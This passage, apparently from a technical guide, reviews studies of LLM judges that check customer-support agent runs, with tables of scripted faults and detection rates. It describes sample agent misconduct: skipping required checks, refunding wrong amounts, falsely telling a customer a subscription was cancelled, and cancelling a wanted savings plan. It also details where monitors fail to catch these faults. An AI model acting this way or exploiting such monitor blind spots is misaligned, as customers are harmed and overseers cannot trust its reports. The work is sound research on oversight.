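A judge may reject a failed run for reasons unrelated to the failure. The simplest check is to show it a nearly identical run without the fault. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) does this with a simulated customer-support desk that handles refund requests. A script completes each request correctly by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the refund policy, checking eligibility, issuing the refund or escalating the case, and replying. A program then makes one change to a correct run and replays it, so the tools respond to the altered actions. This produced 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

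Mohammadi's main measure is paired discrimination:

share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags runs at random.

The table compares two judges, both built on Qwen2.5 14B. One received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The other received every step, with instructions to check each one against the written procedure. Each cell shows the share of faulty runs flagged (the recall), followed by the paired discrimination.

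| Fault | Changes the reply? | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34%, 0.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34%, 0.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74%, 0.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76%, 0.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Stops early | Yes | 100%, 0.66 | 96%, 0.96 |
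| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50%, 0.16 | 18%, 0.18 |

The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge received the same text for the faulty run as for the clean one. Its recall of 34–76% on these faults therefore came from flagging some kinds of reply more often than others, not from detecting the faults. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of the 50 clean runs in three of the four situations that called for escalation. The two faults with the highest recall can occur only where a refund is due. When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four faults fell to 20–26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

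The step-checking judge flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs, but it took about three times as long per run (10.4 seconds instead of 3.5). Mohammadi also tested the two other combinations to separate the effect of seeing the steps from the effect of the instruction. A judge that saw only the reply but was told to check each step scored about zero on the four faults. A judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply scored 0.69. It caught every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. The judge needed to see the steps, and the instruction to check them helped it notice the less obvious faults.

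Neither judge reliably compared the reply with the evidence. In one run, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription, but no subscription appeared in the record. The step-checking judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. It caught one of the four invented promises every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

High recall can mislead even more than it does in the table. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 99% of the faults but also flagged every clean run. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a similar paired measure for judges that check whether answers rely on rules still in force. The measure counts a fault as caught only if the judge names the outdated rule and gives the right reason, which also excludes lucky guesses.

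The step-checking judge's perfect record on four faults comes from a highly controlled test, in which every clean run follows the same script and every faulty run contains a single change. In 75 of the faulty runs, the reply also states a different amount from the one refunded, which gives a judge that sees the steps an extra clue. When Qwen2.5 14B handled 60 requests itself, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, and it also flagged 4 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. These labels are incomplete because the checker can't detect two of the six fault types.

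A hundred clean runs are also too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, nearly half of the runs the judge flagged could be fine.

Both of Mohammadi's judges had access to the customer's request. A judge that infers the goal could be tested on a pair of agents that take the same steps to C, one commanded to reach C and the other to reach B. The judge would receive identical records, so its paired discrimination would be zero however capable it was. Pairing can expose this weakness but can't correct it, and it requires clean runs for comparison, which are easy to script for a refund desk but much harder to produce for open-ended work.

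### Asking about side effects before success

A judge may understand the goal and see every step, yet still overlook harm because the agent completed the task. Lù and Reddy's judge therefore answers four questions in order:

1. Did the agent repeat actions without making progress?
2. Did it take unnecessary actions with unintended side effects?
3. How close to optimal was its performance?
4. Did it complete the task?

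Lù and Reddy put the question about success last so that the judge assesses possible problems before it gives a verdict. They state that this reduces confirmation bias, but they didn't test the same questions in another order. Their pipeline also uses only the answer about success to decide which runs to keep as training data, so other agents can still be trained to imitate a run with recorded side effects.

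Some evidence from written answers suggests that verdicts change depending on whether the judge gives them before or after a critique. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria. Judges that gave a verdict before explaining it tended to mark more criteria as met than judges that wrote a critique first, including more criteria that the answer didn't meet. This fits the idea that considering problems first makes a judge stricter, but stricter judges weren't generally more accurate. Giving the verdict first produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, measured against the majority view of three stronger models.

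Zhang and colleagues also found that a small judge, Qwen2.5 3B, became more lenient when it assessed all the criteria in one call instead of one call per criterion. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Lù and Reddy's judge answers its four questions together, so separate calls might be worth trying, although they would cost more. It is unclear whether either change would affect verdicts about an agent's side effects.

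A judge asked about side effects also needs a standard that doesn't depend on the goal it inferred. When the agent in the earlier example suspends an account instead of closing it, a judge that inferred a request for suspension wouldn't count the suspension as a side effect. A written rule about what the agent may do avoids this problem. In 25 of Mohammadi's runs, the agent refunded the correct amount without checking eligibility, and the step-checking judge flagged all 25 because the procedure requires that check even when the refund is correct.

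### Matching the check to the fault

Suppose the agent that suspends the account works for a bank and also skips the identity check and cancels a savings plan. The table shows which check could catch each fault.

| Fault | Check that could catch it | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The judge infers that the customer wanted a suspension, so the goal fits the outcome | Take the goal from the request before reading the run | The request is missing, and many customers do ask for suspensions |
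| The final reply doesn't reveal that the agent skipped the identity check | Show the judge every step and the procedure, and use matched clean runs to test whether it notices | The judge passes the step anyway, or flags so many correct runs that people ignore it |
| The agent skilfully cancels a savings plan that the customer wanted to keep | Ask about side effects separately, and let the answer affect the result | The judge infers that the cancellation was part of the request |

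If the judge can't see the customer's request, the skipped identity check is the easiest of the three failures to catch, because the bank's procedure applies whatever the customer asked for. A judge that infers the goal from the agent's first few actions might catch the other two, but only if those actions clearly pointed to closing the account.
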